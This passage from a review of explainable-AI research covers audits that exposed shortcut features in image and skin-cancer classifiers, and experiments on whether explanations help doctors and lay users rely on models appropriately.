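Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two models on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network and the other a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that uses statistics about small image patches. Both recognised horses with excellent accuracy. The network's saliency maps highlighted the horse and its rider. For some photographs, the older classifier's maps instead highlighted the lower left corner, where there was a source tag, a bit of text about where the picture came from. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag.

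When the researchers then removed the tag from the photographs, the older classifier's score for "horse" fell sharply, while the network's hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier's output changed from "car" to "horse".

They had found the tag by reading individual maps. Their method for whole collections, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), computes a saliency map for every photograph of a class, shrinks the maps to the same small size and groups those that are bright in similar places. A statistic then indicates how many clearly separate groups there are, and a person looks at each group and decides what it means. For the older classifier's horses, SpRAy found four groups:

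- a horse and rider
- a source tag in upright photographs
- hurdles and other riding equipment
- a source tag in wide photographs.

The tag probably forms two groups because SpRAy compares where the maps are bright, and the tag's relative position depends on the shape of the photograph.

Lapuschkin and colleagues already knew about the tag when they ran SpRAy, so finding it again is weak evidence that the method exposes unknown faults. Their result for aeroplanes is stronger evidence. The neural network accepts only square images, so software fills in the edges of other photographs. In aeroplane photographs, the filling was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers had looked through saliency maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this. With SpRAy, they found an unexpected group of maps, and when they changed how the software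 filled the edges, the network's output changed strongly.

Both faults stay near the edge of the picture, which suits SpRAy because it compares positions. It might not group together cases of reddish lighting, which covers a whole photograph, or cases of stickers, which can be anywhere on the skin.

### Five skin cancer classifiers and two dermatologists

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues developed an audit for faults that have no fixed position. They examined five classifiers, including two consumer smartphone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. The others were DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known academic model; an early version of ModelDerm, a later version of which gained approval in Europe; and a classifier modelled on the winner of a 2020 competition.

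The researchers trained ten image generators, two for each classifier, with one trained on magnified skin photographs and the other on ordinary photographs. Each generator takes a photograph and makes two realistic copies, one that the classifier scores as benign and one that it scores as malignant. The researchers designed the training so that the copies would differ only in ways that move the classifier's output in the intended direction.

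Two dermatologists then examined thousands of these images in pairs, working separately and without knowing which copy was which. For each pair, each dermatologist chose the image that looked more like a melanoma and described the differences in their own words. They had no fixed list of concepts, so they could report differences nobody had suspected.

The most frequent difference for every classifier was darker pigment in the lesion, which dermatologists also use. Several others were suspect.

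| Difference between the copies | Effect on the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Pinker surrounding skin | Direction depends on the classifier |
| Hair | Usually towards benign in magnified photographs, sometimes towards malignant in ordinary ones |
| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Direction depends on the classifier |
| More deeply grooved skin | Towards benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm |
| Darker surrounding skin in ordinary photographs | Towards malignant |

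Deciding which of these should not matter takes judgement. DeGrave and colleagues point out that brown spots can indicate age or past sun exposure, which is a risk factor for melanoma, although no established diagnostic guideline uses them. Pinkness across a whole picture more likely comes from the lighting or the camera, and they consider relying on it almost certainly undesirable.

To test the effect of pinkness directly, the researchers used software to shift the colour of 20,260 magnified photographs and had each classifier score them again. Making the photographs pinker lowered DeepDerm's melanoma score, by up to 0.17, and raised Scanoma's, as the dermatologists' notes had suggested. A clinic could therefore get different results for the same patients if new lamps changed the colour of its photographs.

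This is good evidence that concepts can expose unknown faults, because the dermatologists found the effect of pinkness without looking for it and a separate experiment confirmed it. The other concepts they suspected were not tested this way, because no reliable technique could change them one at a time. The audit also saved less work than grouping saliency maps did, since specialists still had to look at thousands of images. They could report only what they could see and describe, so they may have missed patterns that mean nothing to a dermatologist.

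The audit also showed that agreement with doctors is a poor measure of a classifier's quality. Scanoma's outputs best matched the dermatologists' judgements of the image pairs, although other classifiers predicted the diagnosis more accurately.

### Labelling concepts automatically

Specialists' time is expensive, so some researchers use a second model to label the concepts. *Fostering transparent medical image AI via an image-text foundation model* (Kim, Gadgil and colleagues, 2023) describes MONET, a model trained on 105,550 skin images with descriptions from the medical literature. MONET scores how well a term such as "asymmetrical" or "ulcer" fits a photograph, so researchers can label a large collection without a dermatologist looking at each picture.

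It is unclear whether these labels are better than those of models trained on human labels. Kim, Gadgil and colleagues report that MONET outperformed such models, but the University of Washington's Allen School describes it as comparable to them in *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems* (2024).

The researchers used MONET to audit the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) collection, which has over 70,000 magnified images and is a common source of training data. Lesions with an orange sticker beside them were mostly benign. According to the Allen School, one possible reason is that doctors often used the stickers on children, who tend to have benign lesions. *Toward trustworthy medical AI via leveraging foundation models*, the researchers' account, adds that the relationship between concepts and diagnoses differed among the collection's sources. A classifier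 that learned to associate stickers with benign lesions at one hospital could therefore make mistakes at another.

An audit of the data can reveal a misleading correlation without showing whether a particular classifier relies on it. Both models were given the same PASCAL VOC photographs, with the same source tags, but only one relied on the tags. An auditor who learns about the stickers still has to add them to photographs of melanomas and see whether the score falls.

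*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) applies automatic labels to the model itself. For each unit in a network, SemanticLens collects the photographs that activate the unit most and crops them to the relevant part. It passes the crops through CLIP, a model that encodes images and text as vectors in a shared space. The average of these vectors represents what the unit detects. The auditor provides a list of valid concepts and a list of spurious ones, and the software compares each concept's vector with the unit's by cosine similarity.

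Suppose each vector has two numbers, with "black dots" at (0.8, 0.6) and "ruler" at (1, 0). A unit whose average vector is (0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 0.96 to "black dots" and 0.6 to "ruler", so it counts as valid. A unit whose average vector is (−0.8, 0.6) has similarities of −0.28 and −0.8. It matches neither concept, so the software marks it as unexpected. The auditor can then look at that unit's crops and check how much it contributes to the output.

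SemanticLens's main advantage over TCAV is that it can find unexpected units, whereas TCAV tests only the concepts someone supplies. Dreyer and colleagues report that SemanticLens can find units tied to spurious correlations, along with the training photographs responsible. They also used it to compare a melanoma classifier's concepts with the ABCDE rule, a checklist doctors use for suspicious moles. But the method depends on CLIP. If CLIP confuses a pen mark with a blood vessel, SemanticLens may count a spurious unit as valid, and the dermatologists may never look at that unit.

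### Removing a fault and testing again

Once an audit has confirmed a fault, developers can change the data or the model. For example, they could crop the source tags out of the horse photographs, or add photographs of other animals with the same tag, and then retrain the classifier. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest using the groups they identified to improve the model or the data, and DeGrave and colleagues recommend their method to developers for debugging. Both studies give much stronger evidence about finding faults than about fixing them.

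Karvonen and Marks (2025) attempted the repair in language models that assess job applicants by finding directions for race and gender inside the models and removing them. The simplest way to remove a direction is to subtract the part of the activation that lies along it. Suppose the direction for gender is (0.6, 0.8) and an applicant's activation is (2, 1). The part along the direction has length 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so it is (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting it leaves the model with (0.8, −0.6), which has no component in the gender direction.

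An employer would still have to test the repaired model. Other parts of the activation may still reveal gender. The direction may also carry information about something else, such as years of experience, so removing it could change scores for the wrong reason. The employer can swap the names on otherwise identical applications to check whether the recommendation still changes, and compare the model's accuracy before and after the repair.

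Race and gender are also the first things anyone would check in a hiring model, so the study is evidence that an auditor can use concepts to remove a known problem, but weaker evidence that concepts will reveal an unknown one.

### When nobody suspects the fault

Adebayo and colleagues tested what happens when the auditor doesn't know what to look for. They trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and planted a false signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) in one class of the training images. They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to images from other classes made it choose the signal's class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time for every signal.

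When the researchers tested for each planted signal by name, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but missed the blur. When they compared only the other concepts, the faulty model's scores were statistically indistinguishable from the sound model's, so a hospital that tested only clinical signs would have had no warning.

Saliency maps had a different weakness, false alarms. When a dog photograph contained the tag, a sound model's saliency map looked much like a map that highlights only the tag. The similarity between them was 0.73 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. An auditor could have rejected a sound model on this evidence. TCAV was less prone to false alarms.

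The researchers then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a model that identifies dog breeds, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before. Only some received a warning about possible false signals. The table shows the median answers.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
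|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad saliency maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, people who saw TCAV scores or saliency maps rated the faulty model one point lower than the sound one, so the explanations may have made them a little more careful. But they still rated it 3, the middle of the scale, which would not keep a faulty model out of a hospital.

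These results seem to contradict the discovery of the blue edges in aeroplane photographs, but SpRAy did not need a list of concepts, and the photographs still contained the blue edges. In the strictest test by Adebayo and colleagues, the auditor has only images without the false signal. A hospital that checks a model with its own photographs may be in this position. If its doctors don't use orange stickers, the hospital can't discover from its photographs that the classifier relies on them, and the fault will appear only when a new doctor uses the stickers.

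The study also did not test methods that discover concepts automatically, such as CRAFT or ACE, which found that a model used jerseys to predict "basketball". These methods might do better than TCAV on an unsuspected tag, but they would probably have trouble with a blurred background, which doesn't form a recognisable object.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation when the false signal is unknown, and argues that some may be effective. But even when an explanation contains useful information, a person still has to notice it and object.

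### Seeing a fault and not objecting

People can overlook a fault even when the concept explanation shows it. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) showed 59 people photographs of trespassers near railway tracks. A simulated model labelled each scene "dangerous" or "not dangerous" and explained its answer with five other photographs that it supposedly treated as similar. If all five showed people close to the tracks, the model had used distance, but if they shared the same background, it had used the background, which has no bearing on the danger.

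Each participant rated the model's performance from 0 to 100 in 128 trials. The researchers varied four features independently.

| Feature | Average rating when all five photographs matched the scene | Average rating when they varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Person's action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

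Participants rightly preferred a model that kept track of distance, direction and action. They should also have given lower ratings when the background was always the same, but the difference was small and not statistically significant. For 40 of the 59 people, the background changed their average rating by less than five points. Another 14 preferred the repeated background, and only 5 preferred a varied one.

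When the distances varied, ratings were even slightly higher if the background stayed the same. This pattern is expected from a model that judges danger by the scenery instead of the person's position. An instruction video had warned everyone that explanations can be too similar to the scene and that such a model may fail in new situations.

Müller and Klausing suggest that people may have answered the easier question of what matters for danger, rather than what the model used, and ignored the background because it doesn't affect danger. *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (Müller, 2025) reports a related problem from an earlier experiment with 33 people. They gave lower ratings when the example photographs showed various actions on the tracks than when all of them showed the same action as the original scene. Their ratings were about as low as when every example showed the same wrong action.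 They did not give the model credit for having learned that being on the tracks is what counts.

The participants in both experiments were not safety experts, the model was not real, and nobody asked them to search for faults. A professional auditor might do better. Müller and Klausing also note that concept explanations have helped people in other studies, where the fault appeared as a separate patch, such as a watermark. CRAFT's success with the biased husky-or-wolf classifier is consistent with those results.

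The form of the explanation therefore matters as much as its content. If an auditor shows dermatologists five whole photographs with the same pink light, they may not object. She would do better to show the colour as a separate concept and ask whether it should affect the diagnosis.

### What error analysis by subgroup finds instead

An auditor can also look for faults without an explanation of the model. She divides the test cases into groups, such as men and women or patients with light and dark skin, and compares the model's error rates across them. This requires only the model's outputs, the correct answers and a record of who belongs to which group. Unlike a list of concepts, it measures the harm to patients directly.

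It can miss a shortcut, however. Suppose a classifier outputs "melanoma" whenever it detects a ruler, and the hospital tests it on 1,000 photographs.

| | Ruler in the photograph | No ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 180 of 180 correct | 0 of 20 correct |
| Harmless mole | 0 of 20 correct | 780 of 780 correct |

The classifier is right in 960 cases, or 96%. If rulers are equally common for men and women with the same diagnosis, a comparison by sex shows nothing unusual. Even a comparison by ruler looks harmless, because the classifier is right for 90% of photographs with a ruler and 97.5% of those without. The fault becomes obvious only when the auditor divides the photographs by both ruler and diagnosis, and she has no reason to record rulers unless she already suspects them. A concept audit that lists "ruler" near the top gives her a reason to check, and she can then confirm the fault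 by removing rulers from the photographs.

Error analysis is better than concept-level explanations at finding problems that don't come from a wrong concept. A skin disease classifier may rely on the right signs but recognise them poorly on dark skin because it saw few such examples in training. A dermatologist would find its list of concepts sensible, but comparing error rates across skin tones would reveal that it is less accurate for patients with dark skin.

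Comparing error rates by skin tone requires labels that many collections lack. *Colorimeter-Supervised Skin Tone Estimation from Dermatoscopic Images for Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes software that estimates skin tone from magnified photographs, so that auditors can label public collections on a large scale. MONET could similarly label clinical signs and stickers. But labels can't make up for missing patients. DeGrave and colleagues note that the magnified ISIC photographs they used show mostly light skin, so an error rate for dark skin would depend on very few cases.

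Their audit shows how the two approaches can work together. Earlier research had found that skin classifiers performed worse on darker skin. The dermatologists were not looking for this problem, but they noticed that the "malignant" copies often had darker surrounding skin, especially for the competition-style classifier, which had been trained only on light skin. This suggests a cause, but the generated images could not show whether the classifiers were responding to skin tone or to lighting or camera settings. The hospital could test for the effect of lighting by photographing the same patients under different lamps. If the scores change, the hospital needs to control its lighting better. If errors are still more common on dark skin under good light, the developers need more photographs of patients with dark skin.

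## When does an explanation make people rely on a model only when it is right?

An auditor can spend weeks on a model, but a dermatologist has a few minutes per patient and must act before anyone knows whether the classifier was right. Researchers have run dozens of experiments on whether explanations help people in this position, mostly using importance scores or written reasons, and the results are largely disappointing.

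### Trust, agreement and appropriate reliance

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior, and *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) points out that a person can have one without the other. A bank customer may follow her adviser's advice despite distrusting him, because it seems the best option, or turn down one of his suggestions despite trusting him. A hospital that surveys its doctors' trust in a classifier therefore doesn't learn what they do with its outputs.

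Agreement, the share of decisions that match the model's output, is easy to count but hard to interpret. A doctor who agrees with the classifier in 90 cases out of 100 may have reached the same conclusion by herself in 85 of those 90.

Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. To measure it, Schemmer and colleagues have each person make a decision, see the model's advice and then decide again. They leave out cases where the person and the model agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the advice influenced the person. With a yes-or-no decision, four outcomes remain.

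| First judgement | Advice | Person follows the advice | Person keeps her own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Correct reliance on the model | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

Each row gives one measure. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often a person who was wrong switches to correct advice, and relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often a person who was right resists wrong advice:

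$$\text{RAIR}=\frac{\text{switches to correct advice}}{\text{cases with a wrong first judgement and correct advice}}$$

$$\text{RSR}=\frac{\text{refusals of wrong advice}}{\text{cases with a correct first judgement and wrong advice}}$$

### How accuracy can rise while resistance collapses

Suppose a dermatologist and a classifier disagree about 30 moles. The classifier is right about 20 of them, and the dermatologist is right about the other 10.

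| | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to correct advice | 14 of 20 (RAIR 0.7) | 18 of 20 (RAIR 0.9) |
| Resists wrong advice | 4 of 10 (RSR 0.4) | 1 of 10 (RSR 0.1) |
| Net gain in correct decisions | 14 − 6 = 8 | 18 − 9 = 9 |

With the explanation, the dermatologist follows the classifier's advice 90% of the time whether it is right or wrong, so she no longer distinguishes correct advice from wrong advice. Without it, she followed correct advice slightly more often than wrong advice, 70% of the time against 60%. A hospital that measured only accuracy would still conclude that the explanation had helped a little. Following the classifier every time, which doesn't require a dermatologist, would have produced a net gain of 10, more than she achieved with or without the explanation.

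The gain also depends on the classifier being right in most of the disagreements. If it were right in 10 and wrong in 20, the same habits would leave her with 5 fewer correct decisions without the explanation and 9 fewer with it. This could happen if a hospital bought a new camera that the classifier handles badly.

Both measures score a decision by its outcome, which is a problem when the outcome depends partly on chance. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, describe two loan applications with identical details and the same prediction. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so following the model counts as appropriate for one and inappropriate for the other, although nobody could have told them apart. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether a person follows the model when it can be expected to do better than she would. This is a fairer standard for a loan officer. The two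 measures work well for a mole, because a laboratory can examine it after removal.

### More following, little more discernment

Several experiments resemble the invented example. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review, describes a 200-person experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which explanations affected how often participants switched to correct advice but had no significant effect on how often they resisted wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, so the improvement did not come from catching more errors.

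*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a trade-off. People whose explanations included examples had a higher RAIR than people who saw only feature-based explanations, but a lower RSR than people who saw no explanation. The size of both effects is very uncertain, with intervals of 0.3% to 32.9% for the first and 1.0% to 24.6% for the second.

Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge whether texts were positive or negative and answer logical reasoning questions with a model's help. People and the model together did better than either alone, which researchers call complementary performance. But Fok and Weld point out that people did equally well when they saw only the model's answer and its confidence, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

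Fluent explanations don't seem to make people rely on a model only when it is right. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to judge from a short profile whether someone earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, and three quarters of them also saw its written explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Accuracy was about the same in all groups, but people followed the model more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone.

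The researchers analysed right and wrong predictions separately and found that much of the increase came from the wrong ones. They had not planned this analysis, so it needs repeating. Participants also gave no initial judgement, so it is unknown how often an explanation changed their minds. The extremely persuasive style was no more effective than the neutral one, perhaps because people found it unconvincing.

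Medical training only partly protects people from relying on a model when it is wrong. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) had 85 doctors and medical students examine 80 chest X-rays each, with advice that was wrong in 30% of cases. The advice came by itself, with a saliency map, with a written explanation or with both. Written explanations alone led to significant over-reliance, and adding the map reduced it. In a trial by Jabbour and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2023), clinicians judged written patient cases, and explanations did not protect them from a biased model.

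Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively. Interventions meant to improve it, including explanations, had a positive effect in seven experiments, a negative effect in five and no clear effect in six. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, so they provide little evidence about experts such as experienced dermatologists. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) likewise conclude that explanations have rarely brought the expected benefits.

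### Confidence, responsibility and the order of steps

An explanation can make people more confident in a decision without improving it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people solved visual logic puzzles in three stages, to separate the effect of the model's answer from the effect of its explanation. Accuracy rose after participants saw the answer and then levelled off, while confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which was either a heat map or a written rationale. The study is small, but the effect could matter in medicine, where a dermatologist who becomes more confident without becoming more accurate may be less likely to order another test.

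People may also feel less responsible for a decision when a model's answer appears to come with reasons. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people whether cars were worth more than $15,000. All of them saw a model's answer, and about half also saw SHAP importance scores. The researchers had tampered with the model's inputs so that it was right only half the time. Over twelve cars, participants on average switched to correct advice 0.6 times and gave up a correct answer for wrong advice 1.0 times.

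Afterwards, participants rated how transparent and competent the model seemed and how responsible it was for the outcome. Those who saw the scores found the model more transparent. Perceived transparency was linked to wrong switches in three ways:

| Link between perceived transparency and wrong switches | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through belief in the model's competence | +0.211 |
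| Through responsibility placed on the model | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

The direct link is the one a designer would want, since people who understood the model better gave up fewer correct answers, but the other two links more than cancel it out. However, Matschak and colleagues measured these beliefs after the decisions and did not manipulate them. Someone who had followed the model ten times might have called it competent to justify following it. The stakes were also low, and a doctor who has to answer for a missed melanoma may not hand over responsibility so easily.

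These findings suggest that a clinic should consider when people see an explanation as well as what it contains. Fok and Weld cite evidence that people who see an explanation before forming their own view tend to anchor on it. Matschak and colleagues recommend that users record an independent judgement first. The dermatologists who tested Moleanalyzer pro did this. The clinic also needs these first judgements to calculate RAIR and RSR.

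*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which having to slow down and think made people's reliance more appropriate but the task less pleasant. In a busy clinic, doctors asked to enter a first judgement might start doing so without thinking about it.

### When checking is cheaper than deciding

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, which fits most of these results. Their main example comes from an experiment with mazes by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023). If a person sees only a model's answer that a maze has a way out, she must either believe it or solve the maze. If she also sees the model's proposed path, she can trace it to check whether it crosses a wall.

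The saving can be worked out. Suppose solving a maze takes *d* seconds, checking a path takes *c* seconds, and the model is right with probability *p*. A person who checks first must solve the maze herself only when the check fails, so her average time is *c* + (1 − *p*)*d*. This is less than *d* when

$$c<p\,d$$

If a person takes 60 seconds to solve a problem herself and the model is right 70% of the time, checking the model's answer first saves time on average as long as the check takes less than 42 seconds. A ten-second check brings the average down to 28 seconds, and she still catches every wrong path the model suggests.

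But she could also accept the answer without checking it, which takes no time. Chen, Liao and colleagues summarise Vasconcelos and colleagues' view that people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against deferring to the model. On this view, over-reliance is often a reasonable response to an explanation that takes too much work to use, and making the answer easier to check would help more than telling people to be vigilant.

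Importance scores rarely make a model's answer easier to check. Fok and Weld give the example of a film review that praises the special effects and the theme but ends by calling the film terrible. A model labels the review positive and highlights the praise. The highlighted words are positive, so they look like good evidence, and a reader discovers the mistake only by reading the whole review. By contrast, if someone asks where Einstein was born and the model highlights "born in Ulm" in a trusted encyclopedia, they can check the answer by reading only the highlight.

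Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments, each for one task. They judged that the explanations let people verify the model's answer in five, and in all five, people and model together did better than either alone. Among the other 24, this happened in only three, including both of Bansal and colleagues' tasks, and in those three, people and model together also did better than either alone without explanations.

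This pattern needs testing in new experiments, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results had been published. The five successes also came from mazes, trivia and other questions with definite answers, while the tasks without verification included lending and the treatment of sepsis. Questions that are easy to check may differ from medical ones in other ways, such as how much chance affects the outcome.

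Chen, Liao and colleagues' own experiment suggests that partial evidence can be enough to reduce over-reliance. They asked 26 people to think aloud as they made predictions from tables and texts. Feature-based explanations increased over-reliance. Explanations that showed two similar past cases, with the model's predictions and the true answers, reduced it and led to complementary performance. A person who sees that the model was wrong about both past cases has a reason to doubt its new prediction, even though those cases can't prove the right answer.

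The participants overrode the model because they already had a strong view of the answer, saw that the model relied on the wrong features, or recognised a case it was likely to get wrong. Most of them used machine learning often or considered themselves experts. This may explain why examples helped them, whereas in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* examples made people less likely to resist wrong advice.

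### What this predicts for concepts

If a dermatologist has overlooked black dots at the edge of a lesion, looking for them takes far less effort than examining the whole mole again. The verification account therefore predicts that an explanation that names these dots will help her more than a heat map.

Confirming the concept doesn't confirm the diagnosis, however, because some harmless moles have dots too. Kayser and colleagues' experiment shows why this matters. Three radiologists rated how factually correct each explanation was, separately from whether the advice was right. Explanations helped when both were right or both were wrong. They did harm when a correct diagnosis came with false statements, or a wrong diagnosis with true ones. Applied to the dots, the pattern would look like this:

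| | Classifier is right | Classifier is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The dots are there | She accepts a correct output | She is likely to accept the error |
| The dots are not there | She may reject a correct output | She has a reason to catch the error |

Concept-level explanations should therefore help her reject a diagnosis based on signs that aren't there. They should help little when the classifier detects the signs correctly but gives the wrong diagnosis, and could even make that error more convincing. If she finds that the dots are dirt, she knows only that one reason for the diagnosis was bad, and she still has to diagnose the mole herself.

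Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, it matters less whether an explanation is faithful than whether it can be verified. This is true when the doctor finds the dots named in the explanation, since they are evidence of melanoma whether or not the classifier used them. But when she finds none, an unfaithful explanation may lead her to override an output that was based on another valid sign.

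A loan officer can verify much less. He can check the model's figure for an applicant's debt burden against her bank statements, but he can't know from a correct figure whether she will repay, because that depends on future events. He should catch errors in the data more often, but his judgement of applicants whose data are correct may not improve.

People can't check some concepts, such as a group of image segments that two doctors would name differently, or a value for "financial reliability" that no document records. Such concepts may still make a model seem competent, so they could increase reliance without helping anyone detect its errors. Pointing out a sign that an expert would spot immediately also helps little. The most useful concepts should be easy to miss but easy to confirm once pointed out.

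## Do people decide better when they are given concept explanations?

Chanda and colleagues designed their melanoma classifier to name signs that dermatologists already use, so their experiment directly tests whether concepts help doctors decide. They asked 116 clinicians to diagnose photographs of melanomas and harmless moles in three phases. In the first phase, the clinicians worked without the classifier and marked the signs behind each diagnosis. In the second, they saw the classifier's diagnosis. In the third, they also saw the signs it had detected, described in words and outlined on the photograph.

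The main measure was balanced accuracy, which is the average of a person's success rate on melanomas and her success rate on harmless moles.

| | Working alone | With the diagnosis | With the diagnosis and signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the classifier | Not applicable | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the classifier was wrong | Not applicable | 63.0% | 67.9% |

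The diagnosis by itself improved accuracy by about 6 points. Adding the signs improved it by only another 0.9 points, and a difference at least this large would occur about a third of the time if the signs had no effect (p = 0.34). With the signs, 52 clinicians did better, 34 did worse and 30 did the same. Yet the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by about 12% and their trust in the classifier's by about 18%.

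Some of that trust was probably unwarranted. When the classifier was wrong, clinicians agreed with it slightly more often if they saw the signs, although this increase could be due to chance. The screen showed how certain the classifier was, but clinicians trusted its uncertain diagnoses about as much as its confident ones (6.96 and 6.95 on a ten-point scale).

The signs may also have been harder to check than they sound. Chanda and colleagues compared the signs that different clinicians had marked on the same photograph. Identical lists score 1, and lists with nothing in common score 0. Two people who each mark two signs and share one score 0.5. The average was only 0.28 between clinicians, and 0.27 between clinicians and the classifier. The researchers take the closeness of these averages as evidence that the classifier reasons much as doctors do. But the low average between clinicians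 also means that doctors often disagree about which signs explain a diagnosis, so a dermatologist who can't find a sign may not know whether she or the classifier is mistaken.

One of the concepts, "melanoma simulator", gave doctors almost nothing to check. It means roughly that the mole looks like a melanoma but isn't one, which only restates the diagnosis, whereas a doctor can look for "black dots at the edge". "Melanoma simulator" was the classifier's most common explanation for a harmless mole. One of the dermatologists who labelled the training photographs had used the term for most of the harmless moles, and many participants disagreed with it.

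### A second melanoma study with a small gain

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) tested an improved classifier on 76 dermatologists while tracking their eye movements. Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 photographs, half of them melanomas, first with only the classifier's diagnosis and then with an explanation as well. Average balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013), a gain of about one correct diagnosis in every 36 photographs. Accuracy rose for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

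The researchers suggest several reasons why this study found a significant gain and the earlier one did not. The classifier was more accurate, and the dermatologists only had to give a diagnosis, whereas the earlier participants also rated their confidence and trust. The software also showed only its highest-confidence explanation, while in the earlier study it showed every sign it detected, including doubtful ones.

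People may have done better simply because they were seeing the photographs for the second time. Everyone saw the plain diagnosis first, and no comparison group saw it both times. The researchers cite evidence that doctors rarely remember medical images, but the dermatologists could still have become more used to the task or paid more attention in the second phase. The earlier study used the same order, so practice may also explain part of the rise in confidence it found.

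The results also varied between the two groups of participants. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.0% among the 51 dermatologists whose eyes the researchers tracked by webcam. Among the 25 who used a dedicated eye-tracking device, it rose from 84.0% to 86.3%, a gain that was not statistically significant, though a group of 25 is too small to show whether a gain of about 2 points is real.

The eye movements don't show whether dermatologists checked the signs. Their eyes stopped on more points when they saw explanations, but the screen also had more to look at. They averaged 16.7 stops rather than 14.2 when they agreed with the classifier, and 22.7 rather than 19.6 when they disagreed. When the classifier was wrong, the number of stops did not differ significantly between the phases with and without explanations.

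The new classifier also had a weaker link between its signs and its diagnosis. The earlier one diagnosed melanoma when it detected at least two signs of it. The new one output the signs and the diagnosis separately, and many of its training photographs had no labelled signs, so it learned only the diagnosis from them. A sign shown on the screen could therefore be present in the mole without being the reason for the diagnosis. A doctor can still use such a sign as evidence, but she can't rely on it to explain how the classifier reached its diagnosis.

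The two studies differ on who benefits. In the earlier one, clinicians who regularly discussed dermoscopy, the examination of skin through a magnifying lens, with other specialists gained most from the signs. Clinicians who rarely used dermoscopy did best with the plain diagnosis and lost the most accuracy when shown the signs. The eye-tracking study found no link between experience and benefit, but it measured experience by years of practice rather than familiarity with dermoscopy. A hospital might therefore need to teach its doctors the classifier's terms before showing them its explanations.

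### Fraudulent emails and two species of sparrow

Both melanoma studies compared the same people in different phases, so a second look at the cases could have affected their answers. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to different kinds of help. Participants in its two experiments were recruited online and needed no expertise. In one experiment, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people judged which of two species a sparrow belonged to.

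Each person classified ten items. One group had no help, and another saw only the model's answer. A third group also saw which of six concepts the model had detected, such as "time pressure" in an email or "striped chest" on a bird. A fourth group could change these concepts and see whether the answer changed. The model classified eight of the ten items correctly, and nobody learned during the task whether their answers were correct.

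| Average accuracy | No help | Answer only | Answer and concepts | Concepts that people could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

In both experiments, neither concept group did significantly better than the group that saw only the answer. This weakens the evidence for concepts from the sparrows, where both concept groups did significantly better than people without help and the answer-only group did not.

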